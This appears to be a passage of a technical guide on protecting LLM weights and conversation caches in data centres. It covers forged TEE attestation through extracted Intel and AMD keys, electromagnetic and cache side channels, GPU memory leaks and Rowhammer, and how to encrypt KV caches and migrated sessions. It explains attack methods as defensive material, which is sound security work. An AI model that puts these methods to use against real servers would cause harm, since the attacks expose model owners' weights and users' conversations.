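An attacker who has a Provisioning Certification Key can approve their own report-signing key and forge any report. The forged report can contain the approved software measurement, the broker's fresh nonce, and a transport key whose private half the attacker holds. The key broker finds a valid chain of signatures leading back to Intel and encrypts the weights' decryption key with the attacker's transport key. The attacker needs only one genuine server of their own, not access to the developer's servers.

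The GPU's separate attestation doesn't prevent this. It shows that a genuine GPU in confidential mode signed the evidence, but the verifier normally relies on the attested software in the VM to establish that this GPU is attached to that VM. If the CPU's report is false, that software may not be running. Chuang and colleagues presented NVIDIA evidence from a different computer as their own, then ran two applications, one of them a chat interface for an LLM, without any TEE while passing NVIDIA's attestation. The GPU that supplied the evidence worked as designed, but the conversations were on another machine, where the operator could read them.

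Services that accept any machine with a valid report are the most exposed. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes WireTap, an attack on DDR4 memory that preceded TEE.fail. The WireTap researchers extracted a signing key from an SGX machine in under 45 minutes. They also used a false report to join Secret's test network and received the network's secret seed. They advise such networks to require further permission before trusting a machine.

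### Extracting AMD's root seed with software alone

Shen and Qin's own attack, made public in May 2026, needs no interposer. It applies to EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, and they carried it out on an EPYC 7413. The attacker must have administrator control of the host and be able to rewrite the motherboard firmware. A host operator normally has both abilities, and many servers allow firmware rewrites through their remote-management controller.

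AMD had designed its attestation keys to survive a compromise of old firmware. Each chip contains a secret root seed, from which it derives a chain of seeds with a one-way hash function H:

S_255 = root seed,  S_(v−1) = H(S_v)

In simplified form, firmware with security version v can use only the seed S_v and the seeds for earlier versions. An attacker who breaks version 10 can calculate the seed for version 9 but can't reverse the hash to get the one for version 11. A report signed with the version 11 key should therefore prove that the newer firmware is running. However, an attacker who gets the root seed can calculate every seed in the chain.

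Shen and Qin first exploited a flaw described in a 2021 AMD bulletin to run their own code on the AMD Secure Processor, the small processor that signs attestation reports. The flaw is in permanent start-up code, so an attacker can reinstall the vulnerable firmware even after an update. They then recovered the root seed from the chip's fuses, which store bits permanently. AMD had blocked software from reading these fuses but not from writing to them. One of their two methods sets a bit to 1 and checks whether the derived key changes, which happens only if the bit was 0.

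An attacker who has the seed can forge reports for any firmware version, so requiring the latest version gives no protection on Milan. In a reply that Shen and Qin reproduce, AMD said the fuse attack did not seem to require action because it depends on an older, already disclosed flaw. This doesn't answer the objection, since AMD introduced the versioned keys so that flaws in old firmware would not affect trust in new firmware. A cautious developer should configure the broker to refuse Milan processors and test that it rejects otherwise valid evidence from one.

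### What Intel and AMD exclude

In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it does not plan to mitigate TEE.fail because SEV-SNP was not meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel (2025) also treats the attack as out of scope, and says it extends to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a microcode update can't change the memory encryption in current CPUs.

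These exclusions are consistent with what the companies published before the attacks. But many services use TEEs so that customers don't have to trust the operator, who has physical access to the hardware. Unless the hardware changes, customers have to find out who has physical possession of the machine.

### Better memory encryption

Repeated ciphertexts would disappear if the encryption included a value that changed with every write. Intel's SGX for personal computers worked this way. Intel dropped this protection from the server version when it raised the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

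An authentication code for each block doesn't prevent replay without a counter, and there are too many counters to keep on the chip. Some designs therefore store the counters in memory and protect them with an integrity tree, a hierarchy of codes whose top stays inside the CPU. The tree requires extra reads, which make this approach slow for large memories.

Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues (2022), in *SecDDR*, propose a method with less overhead. The CPU and the memory module each count their exchanges and use the current count to encrypt the authentication code on the bus, so a code recorded earlier will not be accepted later. In their evaluation, performance stayed within 1% of memory that was only encrypted with AES-XTS, and was on average 18.8% better than with an integrity tree.

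SecDDR is designed to stop attackers from substituting old data, but with AES-XTS, ciphertexts would still repeat. Stopping TEE.fail as well would require an encryption mode with counters, which SecDDR supports but which runs more slowly. The data owner would also have to trust the memory chip maker, because the chips contain part of the security logic. A software update cannot add these protections to existing servers.

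### Proving who has the machine

For current hardware, the practical alternative is to check where a server is or who manages it. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), from the Japanese company Acompany, describes a simple version. The organisation that runs the servers reads each CPU's unique identifier and signs a certificate for it. A verifier performs normal attestation and then checks that the CPU named in the evidence has such a certificate. An attacker who steals a key from their own server can forge reports only for that server's CPU, which has no certificate. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines.

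Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work much the same way for SGX and TDX. AMD offers the VLEK, an attestation key tied to a cloud provider instead of a single chip.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) links the CPU's report to evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that records which software a computer has started. The cloud provider certifies the TPM, and the verifier compares measurements that appear in both sets of evidence. The prototype ran on Intel TDX servers in Google Cloud. The similarly named Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of CPUs whose location its members have verified.

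| Method | What it establishes | Who must be trusted in addition to the chip maker | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | An organisation has listed this CPU | That organisation | No protection from the organisation itself |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | The owner has listed this CPU | The owner | SGX and TDX only |
| AMD's VLEK | The report comes from a particular cloud provider | The provider | SEV-SNP only, and in principle only for cloud providers |
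| TPM link by Rezabek and colleagues | The VM runs on the provider's hardware | The provider, and the TPM | TPM evidence takes 300 to 550 ms, and SEV-SNP lacks the necessary measurements |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Members have verified the CPU's location | A majority of the members | Costly checks for each machine |

All these methods require the customer to place some trust in the operator, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary. The operator's software still can't read the VM, but the customer has to trust the operator's staff not to attach an interposer. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would lose more in reputation than it could gain from such an attack. That is plausible for a large provider and an ordinary customer, but less so when a government can compel the provider or when the weights belong to a leading developer.

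The argument fails when a developer's customer, such as a bank, runs the hardware, because the customer's certificate then confirms only that the customer controls the machine. The developer must either have an independent party guard the servers or accept the risk.

A list of CPUs also doesn't help if someone extracted the key before the organisation bought the server. Sakurai leaves this to the organisation's purchasing controls and suggests resetting a machine's attestation data before use. The Milan attack creates a similar problem, because an intruder with administrator rights could take the seed from a listed server and later forge reports that appear to come from it. The VLEK may not help either, since Shen and Qin note that AMD delivers it through a channel secured by the chip's own key.

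To test such a system, an auditor can send the key broker a key request from a genuine, fully updated server that is not on the list. The broker should refuse it. The auditor should then remove a server from the list and repeat the request from that server.

### Recovering weights from electromagnetic emissions

Every time a chip changes a stored bit, it uses a little power and emits a weak electromagnetic signal. An attacker who knows a model's inputs can use this signal to test guesses about its weights. A processor calculates a weighted sum step by step:

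s_i = s_(i−1) + w_i x_i

Here x_i is a known input and w_i is the unknown weight. For every possible value of w_i, the attacker predicts how many bits will flip when s_i replaces s_(i−1) in the chip. After recording the signal many times with different inputs, the attacker picks the value whose predictions correlate best with it.

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) did this on NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers for devices such as cameras and drones. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Tensor Cores, the units that perform most matrix multiplication in modern GPUs, and made a first attempt on an LLM.

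| Attack | Device | Model | Measurement effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano, opened | Variant of the image model EfficientNet, 16-bit weights | 10 days of recording, 1–2 days of processing | Weights at six minutes each |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Orin Nano, opened | The same, 8-bit weights | 1 day of recording, 1 day of processing | Weights at five minutes each |
| Kraken | Jetson Orin Nano, probe at the chip | Two-layer image model | 100,000 or 300,000 recordings on average (the paper gives both) | All 288 weights of the first layer |
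| Kraken | RTX 4090, antenna 1 metre away behind glass | Llama 3.2 1B | 2 million recordings | Information about single weights |

The LLM result is much weaker than the others. The attacker already knew seven of the eight weights in a group and had to find the last among 5,106 candidates. The correct value ranked first for a weight in the query matrix, fifth for one in the key matrix and twelfth for one in the value matrix. Without the neighbouring weights, the attacker would face up to 2^44 combinations for each weight and would also have to hold part of the calculation constant. That is difficult in an LLM because the lookup table determines the vector for each token. Kraken calls the long-distance attack a proof of concept that is not yet practical.

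Model size is another obstacle. At BarraCUDA's rate of five minutes per weight, extracting the eight billion weights of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 76,000 years on one analysis machine. A company that fine-tunes an open model with LoRA, a method that adds small matrices to the original ones, has far fewer secret weights. A typical small adapter on the key matrices of all 32 layers would have about 1.3 million weights, which would take about 12 years to extract at the same rate. An attacker can also divide the work among many machines. These estimates assume that the method works as well on an LLM as on a small image model, which neither paper shows. Neither team attacked a data-centre GPU such as the H100.

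The antenna did reveal how many tokens the LLM generated, because each token produced a visible burst of activity. A nearby attacker could therefore learn the length of an answer well before they could extract the model.

Kraken says metal shielding should stop the long-distance attack. Against a probe at the chip, it suggests masking, which mixes random values into the calculation, or shuffling the order of the calculation's steps, but it gives no overhead figures for an LLM. NVIDIA acknowledged the BarraCUDA findings and recommends preventing physical access. An engineer can check for leakage by recording the signal during one set of runs with a fixed test weight and another with random values in its place. A statistical difference between the two sets shows that the signal depends on the weight, though not that an attacker could recover it.

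Some servers also let software read their power use. Shen and Qin cite attacks that extracted cryptographic secrets from SEV through power-reporting interfaces and performance counters. The host operator controls these interfaces, so blocking them in the VM isn't enough. Newer AMD processors can protect the performance counters, and a verifier should require that protection where available.

### Leaks between users of the same hardware

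In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Sorensen and Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits found that some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear local memory, a small and fast working area, between programs. A second program on the same GPU could read whatever the first had left there. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, about 181 MB leaked during each query to a model with seven billion weights, enough to reconstruct the model's answer.

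The remedy is to clear local memory, through a driver update or in the program itself, before another program can use it. To test this, one process fills the memory with a known pattern and a second, running under another account, looks for it. The test should cover each combination of GPU and driver in use, because an update to either may change the result.

The CPU's cache can expose tokens when a model runs on a shared computer. To process a token, the software reads the token's row in the lookup table, and the CPU keeps a copy of recently read data in its cache. A second program that shares the table in memory can time its own reads to find which row is cached and infer the token. Gao and colleagues used this effect in *I Know What You Said* (2025) to reconstruct both prompts and answers from local LLM software.

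Giving each user a private copy of the weight file removes the shared memory that makes this attack precise, but it uses more memory. Keeping the lookup table on the GPU or reserving the machine for one customer also helps. An operator can test for the leak by running known prompts beside a monitoring program and checking whether the program identifies the tokens more often than chance.

Links between GPUs leak less detail. In *NVBleed*, also from 2025, Zhang and colleagues used delays and activity counters on NVLink to identify which of 18 applications another user was running. They did not recover prompts or weights. NVLink encryption hides the contents of the traffic but would not by itself hide how busy the link is. Giving one customer all the GPUs on a link prevents other customers from taking these measurements, and restricting access to the counters removes one of the signals. A tester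 can check for the leak by alternating between two known workloads in one VM and trying to identify from a second VM which one is running.

Rowhammer instead lets an attacker change data without permission to write to it. Reading the same rows of a memory chip very rapidly can flip bits in neighbouring rows. In *GPUHammer*, published in 2025, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto produced eight bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000. A single flip reduced an image model's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit floating-point weight can turn 0.01 into about 655.

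The attack damaged the model without revealing its weights. A flipped bit could do more harm if it changed the tables that control access to memory. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues note that attackers have taken over entire servers through faults in CPU memory.

The main countermeasure is error-correcting memory (ECC), which repairs single flipped bits. In the Toronto team's tests on the A6000, ECC slowed machine-learning inference by up to 10% and used 6.25% of the memory. An operator should confirm that ECC is on, run a Rowhammer test on a spare GPU of the same type, and compare hashes of the weights in GPU memory from before and after the test. The operator should also monitor the error counters, since a sudden rise in corrected errors may be the only sign of an attempted attack.

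## Encrypting KV caches on disk and between machines

A service with many long conversations produces far more KV cache than its GPUs can hold. The serving software therefore copies caches to host memory, SSDs and other machines, where confidential GPU mode no longer protects them. Much of this software leaves the copies unencrypted unless the operator changes the settings.

### Why caches leave the GPU

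A coding agent resends its whole history at every step, so a server that keeps the cache can skip most of the prefill. *Gandalf* (2026), a proposal for making SSDs last longer under this load, estimates from two one-day traces of Claude Code sessions that typical hybrid models would generate 81 to 240 TB of cache a day. Sessions active at the same time needed up to 8.6 TB.

At this rate, according to *Tutti* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 2 TB of host memory holds about five minutes of cache, while the 100 TB of SSDs that fit in one server hold more than an hour.

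How much time is saved by loading a stored KV cache instead of recomputing it depends on the model. Ding, Nishant and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference*. They work for Marvell, which makes memory hardware for this purpose. For a Llama model with 405 billion weights on eight H200 GPUs, loading was up to 100 times faster than recomputing from host memory and up to 9.7 times faster from SSD. For an 8-billion-weight model on one H200, loading from host memory was still 1.5 to 17.2 times faster, but loading from SSD was only 0.38 to 1.27 times as fast as recomputing. An operator of a small model may therefore lose little by never writing caches to disk, which is also the safest choice.

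Caches also leave the GPU when prefill and decode run on different machines, when several servers share a pool of common prefixes, or when a live session moves to another server.

### Where plaintext appears

The server first copies a KV cache block to host memory and then writes it to the SSD through the operating system's file system, as *Unified KV Pooling to Accelerate Long-Context LLM Serving* (2026) describes. On an ordinary server, the block is plaintext at each stage, and the operating system may keep another copy in its page cache.

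In *Characterizing Predictability—Throughput Trade-offs of KV-Cache SSD Offloading in LMCache*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) found copies of cache files in the page cache when they tested LMCache, an open-source program that stores and moves KV caches for vLLM and similar servers. An older version of LMCache seemed to read almost nothing from the SSD, even when prompts repeated, because the page cache supplied the files. After they emptied the page cache, rereading about 1 GB took 683 milliseconds.

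A newer version bypassed the page cache with direct I/O. Its average TTFT for repeated prompts was 93 milliseconds, compared with 27 milliseconds for the older version, though the two setups also used different SSDs and versions of vLLM. If LMCache encrypts a block before writing it, the page cache contains only ciphertext, so an operator doesn't have to accept this delay to keep the data secret.

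Newer designs move data directly between the GPU and the SSD. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage avoids the copy in host memory. This removes one plaintext copy, but it also means CPU software can't encrypt the block, so the GPU or the drive has to. These designs are attractive for their speed. Qiu and colleagues' system, in which the GPU also issues the disk requests, cut TTFT by 78.3% compared with LMCache using GPUDirect Storage.

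Transfers between machines usually use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards read and write memory without going through the operating system each time. In the older form that Ding and colleagues describe, a cache travels from the prefill machine to the decode machine in five steps:

1. The prefill GPU has the cache in its memory.
2. The CPU has it copied over PCIe to a staging buffer in host memory, where the host operator can read it.
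3. The network card fetches it from the buffer and sends it through cables and switches, where someone with a tap can read it.
4. The receiving card writes it to a second staging buffer, which the second machine's host operator can read.
5. It crosses PCIe again and enters the decode GPU's memory.

Without added encryption, the cache is plaintext throughout. GPUDirect RDMA removes both staging buffers by letting the network cards access GPU memory directly, but the data is still plaintext in the cards and on the network. *SAC* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that LMCache and Mooncake, a similar system, use staging buffers for their remote pools.

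*fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the sender in a one-sided write needs only the destination's memory address and a "remote key". The remote key is a permission number and does not encrypt the data. The receiving CPU takes no part in the write, so a forged or altered block could reach GPU memory without any software checking it. If blocks carry authentication tags, the receiver must verify the tags before the model uses the data.

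Confidential GPU mode alone doesn't protect a KV cache sent between machines. The network card is outside the trusted environment and can't read the GPU's protected region, so the cache has to pass through the confidential VM. The VM decrypts what the GPU sent and must encrypt it again under a key it shares with the receiving VM. If the software omits the second encryption, it has to put plaintext in shared memory for the network card to fetch, and the host operator can read it there.

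### What the software encrypts by default

vLLM's *Security* page, in the edition for version 0.10.2, describes all communication between machines as "insecure by default", including KV cache transfers. It tells operators to put the machines on an isolated network.

LMCache can optionally encrypt KV caches in remote stores, according to its *Secondary KV Storage* documentation. In a blog post, LMCache (2026) explains that many customers' caches may share one store, where a misconfigured access policy, a snapshot or a storage administrator could expose them all. The encryption protects only that store, so host and GPU memory still contain plaintext.

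MemKV, a cache store from MinIO, authenticates the header of each request but not the cache data. Over TCP, it sends the data unencrypted and does not support TLS, so someone on the network could read the data or change it without detection. MinIO recommends TCP only on trusted networks.

Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for spreading inference over many machines, can optionally encrypt requests and responses between the front end and the GPU servers, according to NVIDIA's *TLS* documentation. The KV caches travel separately through NIXL, NVIDIA's transfer library, so turning on TLS for requests does not guarantee that the caches are encrypted.

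Sending caches over TCP to use TLS would be very slow. NVIDIA's *Disaggregated Inference Communication Guide* gives a time to first token of about 98 seconds over TCP, compared with 200 to 500 milliseconds with RDMA.

NIXL relies on the communication libraries UCX or libfabric, and Mooncake's Transfer Engine sets up RDMA connections between pairs of network cards. The usual RDMA protocols don't encrypt data themselves, so an operator of either system should assume that caches travel as plaintext until a test shows otherwise. One test is to save a cache block at the sender, record the traffic during its transfer, and search the recording for the block's bytes. The recording has to come from a switch or the network card, because RDMA traffic bypasses the operating system's usual capture tools.

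An isolated network is weak protection if the transfer software has flaws. A vLLM security advisory describes a flaw in PyNcclPipe, which carries caches between machines. An attacker could take control of the server by sending PyNcclPipe malicious data. The developers intended the interface to be reachable only at a private address, but the default behaviour didn't enforce this.

Encrypting stored blocks doesn't help if the attacker controls the program that decrypts them. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, demonstrated this with another vLLM flaw, CVE-2025-24357, which affected versions before 0.8.0. They replaced the function that looks up each request's cache blocks with one that always returned the first request's blocks. When two test users introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, the server greeted both as Alice. The mix-up happened inside the GPU, after any decryption.

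### Choosing where to encrypt

| Measure | What it protects | Where plaintext remains |
|---|---|---|
| Self-encrypting disk | A stolen or discarded drive | The running server, the link to the drive and the network |
| MACsec | Each cable between neighbouring Ethernet devices | Both machines and every switch |
| IPsec in the operating system | Ordinary network traffic between two machines | Both machines, and RDMA traffic, which bypasses the operating system |
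| Encryption in the network card | The path between the two cards, including switches | Both machines, up to and including the cards |
| Encryption of each cache block | Disks, remote stores and networks | The program that encrypts and the GPU |
| Protected memory | Swapped caches on one machine | The protected memory and the GPU |

MACsec and network-card encryption suit an operator who trusts the machines but not the cables between them. Both need suitable hardware, and neither encrypts caches held in a remote store. A self-encrypting disk also works with GPUDirect Storage because it encrypts all data it receives.

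Block encryption covers more cases because the same ciphertext can go to a disk, a remote store or another machine. It is the best general choice when the operator doesn't control the storage or the network. If the host operator might also be an attacker, software inside a confidential VM should do the encrypting.

### How to encrypt a cache block

The envelope encryption used for weights also works for KV caches, encrypting cache blocks instead of shards. Each session gets a random data key, and the customer's key wraps it.

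Separate customer keys limit the damage from a stolen key, but they prevent customers from sharing cached prefixes. A 2,000-token system prompt takes 250 MiB of cache in Llama-3.1-8B, so separate copies for 1,000 customers would take about 244 GiB. The operator can avoid this duplication by encrypting the system prompt's cache under a common key and reserving customer keys for the text that follows. The common key must never be used to encrypt a block that contains customer text.

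Each block needs its own nonce. If two blocks b₁ and b₂ have the same key and nonce, their ciphertexts satisfy

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = b₁ ⊕ b₂

so anyone who knows one block can calculate the other. Reusing a nonce can also let an attacker forge tags.

*A Flat KV Cache Storage Architecture for LLM Serving* (2026) points out that the server writes a cache block once and never changes it. Each block therefore needs only one encryption, which makes nonces easier to manage. Random 96-bit nonces are suitable, but NIST limits them to about 4.3 billion encryptions per key. A service that stored 240 TB a day in 2 MiB blocks would reach that limit in about five weeks under a single key, but would never reach it with a separate key for each session.

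Deriving the nonce from the block's tokens is unsafe. Because of rounding, two servers that process the same text can get slightly different cache values, and would then encrypt different data under the same nonce.

The authenticated label should include the model and its version, the number format, the customer, the block's position and the text before it. vLLM already calculates a suitable value for the last two. It identifies each full block by a hash of the block's tokens and the previous block's hash (Kanichai, De Matteis and Trivedi, 2026, *Building py-kvcache*), so the hash depends on the whole prompt up to that point.

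This hash can also leak text. Kanichai and colleagues note that LMCache names its disk files with a hash of the prefix and the model's settings. If the hash uses no secret, someone who can list the files can test guesses about a prompt without decrypting anything or having the weights. For example, if a form letter is public except for a four-digit code, an attacker can hash all 10,000 versions and check which file name exists. Adding a secret customer key to the hash prevents this.

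### What an incomplete label permits

Suppose an attacker can write to the cache store but has no keys. The table shows what the attacker could do if the label omitted one item.

| Omitted item | Possible attack |
|---|---|
| Customer, where customers share a key | Put Alice's block where the server expects Bob's |
| Model version | Load a block from one fine-tuned version into another, which may give wrong answers |
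| Position and preceding text | Replace the block that contains a safety instruction with a harmless one from the same session |
| Version number, where software reuses a storage slot | Put back an earlier block that the server has since replaced |

In the first attack, the server decrypts Alice's block, finds a valid tag, and gives the block to the model as part of Bob's conversation. If Bob is the attacker, he can then ask the model to repeat what came before. He may get only a rough version of Alice's text, as in the injection attack on stolen caches, but he needs neither her key nor the weights.

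A complete label helps only if the server derives the expected label from the request it is serving. If the server reads the expected label from the stored file instead, Alice's block will pass the check even when it is loaded for another user's request, because the file contains Alice's label. A tester can create two accounts, swap their stored blocks, and confirm that the server rejects both and recomputes the caches.

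### Expiry and deletion

Deleting a cache file doesn't reliably erase it. An SSD may keep the old data in cells it hasn't reused, and snapshots or backups may contain other copies. Destroying the session's data key makes all these copies unreadable at once. The key service can do this when a session expires or a customer asks for deletion.

A backup of the wrapped data key undoes the deletion if the customer's key still exists. The operator should keep wrapped session keys out of backups, or change the customer's key regularly and destroy the old one. Any server that has the data key in memory must also wipe it and the decrypted blocks. To test the procedure, an engineer can take a snapshot, delete a session, restore the snapshot and try to load the cache.

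If someone later steals the weights, encrypted caches recorded earlier stay unreadable as long as their keys no longer exist.

### Keeping swapped caches in protected memory

GIFT, a system by Shi and colleagues, avoids encrypting swapped caches and also addresses the Alice and Bob attack. It moves the keys and control of the GPU from the serving program to a monitor, a separate program of 5,600 lines. The serving program still decides when each request runs, but it handles only data encrypted under a different key for each user.

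The monitor records which user owns each part of GPU memory. Before it starts a GPU program, it checks which data the program will combine, and refuses to start it if the data belong to different users. In the attack on vLLM, the monitor would detect that Bob's request was about to use Alice's blocks.

When GPU memory runs short, the monitor moves caches to its own protected memory, which the serving program can't read. Shi and colleagues tested this with OPT-13B, a 13-billion-weight model, on an A800 GPU. Encrypting the swapped caches and giving them to the serving program reduced throughput by 11%, while keeping them in protected memory reduced it by 1.9%.

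Shi and colleagues give the size of OPT-13B's cache as 400 KB per token, which appears to be half the true value. The model has 40 layers, each with a full set of key-value heads, so each layer stores 5,120 numbers for keys and 5,120 for values per token. At 16 bits per number, the cache takes 2 × 40 × 5,120 × 2 = 819,200 bytes per token. 400 KB would be right for 8-bit numbers. The throughput results don't depend on this figure, because Shi and colleagues measured them directly.

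In the basic version of GIFT, the host operator can still read the protected memory. A second version, GIFT-CC, puts the monitor in a confidential VM. GIFT-CC reduced throughput by up to 6.7% compared with an unprotected server, or 10.7% with speculative decoding, a technique that drafts several tokens ahead. Swapping was light in these tests, and heavier swapping would reduce throughput further because every cache must cross the encrypted link to the GPU.

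GIFT needs a rule for each kind of GPU program, and people still write these rules partly by hand. Its published library covers 29 kinds. Protected memory is also limited to one machine, so a cache sent to an SSD or another server still needs encryption.

### Is encryption too slow?

An operator might leave caches unencrypted because they are large. The Llama-3.1-8B cache for 32,768 tokens is 4 GiB (4.29 GB). Yin and Wang, of the confidential-computing vendor Phala, measured transfers to and from an H200 in confidential mode at 10.03 and 10.35 GB/s. At about 10.2 GB/s, this cache takes 0.42 seconds to transfer, compared with 0.08 seconds at about 55 GB/s without confidential mode.

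The extra third of a second is noticeable, but recomputing the cache would take longer. Prefill for 32,768 tokens needs roughly 8 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, which takes about 1.6 seconds on an H200 at half its peak speed. Reusing the cache is therefore still faster for long prompts. For short prompts, Ding and colleagues found that loading the cache was only 1.5 times faster than recomputing it, so a link five times slower could remove the benefit.

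Much of the time spent sending the cache to a decode machine can overlap with prefill. Licker and colleagues transfer caches one layer at a time, so the first layers can leave while the GPU is still working on later ones. In the 4 GiB example, each layer's share is 128 MiB and takes about 13 milliseconds to leave a GPU in confidential mode. Prefill takes about 50 milliseconds per layer by the same estimate, so most of the transfer could finish before prefill does. The serving software has to schedule the copies carefully, because even background copies block the program in confidential mode.

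The cipher is fast if the processor has hardware support for it. At the 13.9 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid measured for one CPU core, encrypting 4 GiB takes 0.31 seconds, and several cores can share the blocks. Keeping up with a 400-gigabit network card would take about four cores at each end. When Yin and Wang turned off the CPU's basic encryption instructions, the total transfer speed in both directions fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s. Turning off only the wider, faster versions of these instructions reduced the speed by 3.4%, so a faster cipher would have helped little.

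Scheduling can add more delay than encryption. Yin and Wang used a B300 to restore a 1.1 GiB prefix for each request to the small model Qwen2.5-3B. Confidential mode raised the time to first token with the prefix already cached (warm TTFT) from 405 to 935 milliseconds. At their measured transfer speeds, the slower link accounts for only about 84 of the extra 530 milliseconds.

Most of the delay came from vLLM's mechanism for overlapping these large copies with the small ones needed at each decode step. Turning off the overlap reduced TTFT from 935 to 413 milliseconds, 8 more than without confidential mode. That drop is too large to dismiss as noise, but the size of the remaining delay is uncertain because these are single runs and 8 milliseconds is less than the slower link should add.

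An operator can also move less data. By default, vLLM offloaded many blocks that no later request used. Yin and Wang, testing on an RTX Pro 6000 in confidential mode, changed the policy to save a block only after the server had seen it twice. The amount offloaded fell from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB, and the warm time to first token fell from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds. The new policy also left far less of the users' text outside the GPU.

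Sparse attention makes block encryption less convenient. Ma and colleagues store DeepSeek-V3.2's cache in a memory pool shared by several servers, and the GPU fetches only the 2,048 most relevant entries in each layer. If the cache were encrypted in blocks, the GPU would have to fetch and decrypt a whole block to use one entry. Encrypting each 1,152-byte entry separately would add a 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag, making it 2.4% larger, but the GPU would then have to decrypt thousands of small pieces at every step. Ma and colleagues' measurements don't include encryption, so the overhead of protecting such a pool is still unknown.

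## Moving a running session or virtual machine

Operators move running sessions to empty a server for maintenance, to balance load, or to make room for another model. They can send the conversation's tokens, its KV cache, or an image of the whole process or virtual machine, which includes the weights. The table compares these options for a 32,768-token conversation on Llama-3.1-8B.

| What moves | Size | What the destination does | Who could read it if unencrypted |
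|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 128 KiB, at 4 bytes each | Recomputes the cache | Anyone with the model's vocabulary |
| KV cache | 4 GiB | Continues from the cache | An attacker with the weights, and in part one without them |
| Process or VM image | At least 20 GB | Restores the whole program | Anyone, and they would also get the weights |

### Sending the tokens

Fu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *ServerlessLLM*, introduced token-based migration for services that run many models on shared servers. Suppose a server has model B's files in memory, but its GPU is busy with a conversation on model A. The scheduler can move that conversation and start B where its files already are:

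1. Another server loads model A.
2. The source sends it the prompt and the answer so far, as tokens, and keeps generating.
3. The destination rebuilds the KV cache from these tokens.
4. When the destination has nearly caught up, the source stops and sends the full list of tokens to the request router, which forwards it to the destination.

The destination can catch up because prefill is much faster than decode. While it rebuilds the cache for 1,000 tokens, the source generates only about 100 more. The destination processes those in about a tenth of the time, so the gap shrinks quickly.

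Fu and colleagues argue that recomputing the cache is generally much faster than sending it, but this depends on the network. Their test cluster had 10-gigabit Ethernet, which takes about 3.4 seconds to send 4 GiB. A 400-gigabit link takes less than 0.1 seconds. Moving the cache off a GPU in confidential mode takes another 0.4 seconds, but sending it over the faster link is still quicker than recomputing it on an H200, which takes 1.6 seconds.

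On fast networks, operators therefore often send the cache. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (Yoon and Yu, 2026) reports that Mooncake and DeepSeek send a conversation's full cache to a decode machine at every turn. For Llama-3.1-70B, the cache for a 64K-token context takes about 21 GB, while the tokens themselves take 256 KiB. In a trace of coding agents, the median step added only 1,100 tokens to a context of about 67,000, so nearly all of this traffic resends the cache for earlier text. An operator can avoid most of it by keeping each session on one decode machine. In Yoon and Yu's model, only 7.6% of turns then needed a cache that the machine no longer had.

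Token-based migration is still used to recover from failures. NVIDIA's *Request Migration* describes how Dynamo's front end, which receives users' requests, keeps the tokens of every active request. If a GPU server fails, the front end sends the tokens to another server, which continues the answer. The feature is off by default and doesn't cover requests for several alternative answers or for output in a fixed format such as a JSON schema. For a fixed format, the server tracks its position in the format separately, so a new server would start again from the beginning of the format.

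Tokens are much smaller than a cache but just as sensitive, because anyone with the vocabulary can turn them back into text without the weights or a search. One CPU core can encrypt 128 KiB in about 10 microseconds, so encrypting them before sending adds very little delay. The front end also needs protection. It always handles users' text, but with migration switched on it also keeps the text of every active conversation in memory. If it runs outside a confidential VM, the host operator can read these conversations even when every GPU is in confidential mode.

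### Checkpointing a program and its GPU

A checkpoint saves a running program's state as an image that another machine can use to restore the program. *PARALLELGPUOS* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method. The operating system stops the program, waits for the GPU to finish its current work, and copies the CPU's memory along with the GPU's memory, settings and any programs still waiting to run.

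For a server running Llama 2 13B, this meant copying about 50 GB. The weights account for 26 GB at 16 bits per number, and the rest presumably includes KV caches and working memory. An unencrypted image therefore contains the weights, users' caches and any decryption keys in the CPU's memory. It also contains the program that runs the model, so a thief with a compatible GPU could run it without knowing the architecture.

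Huang and colleagues' own system, POS, makes most of the copy while the model keeps running. It intercepts each command to the GPU and identifies which memory the command will change, to keep the copy consistent. This reduced the interruption from 7.9 seconds to 0.4 seconds. POS needs no cooperation from the application, which is useful to a cloud provider but also lets the host operator of an ordinary server checkpoint a developer's model without the developer's help.

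POS can write the image to host memory, another machine's memory or an SSD, and each copy needs the same protection as the weight files. For the CPU part, POS uses CRIU, a Linux checkpoint tool that normally writes its image to disk. *Seamless Transitions* (Attar-Khorasani, Sherpa and colleagues, 2025) describes a CRIU option that sends memory directly to the destination. This leaves no file to erase at the source, but the operator still has to encrypt the connection.

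The host operator can't checkpoint a confidential VM this way, because the host can't read the VM's memory or intercept its GPU commands. Software inside the VM could still make a checkpoint image. Before writing the image anywhere else, the software should encrypt it with a key that the key broker releases only to an attested destination.

### Moving a confidential VM

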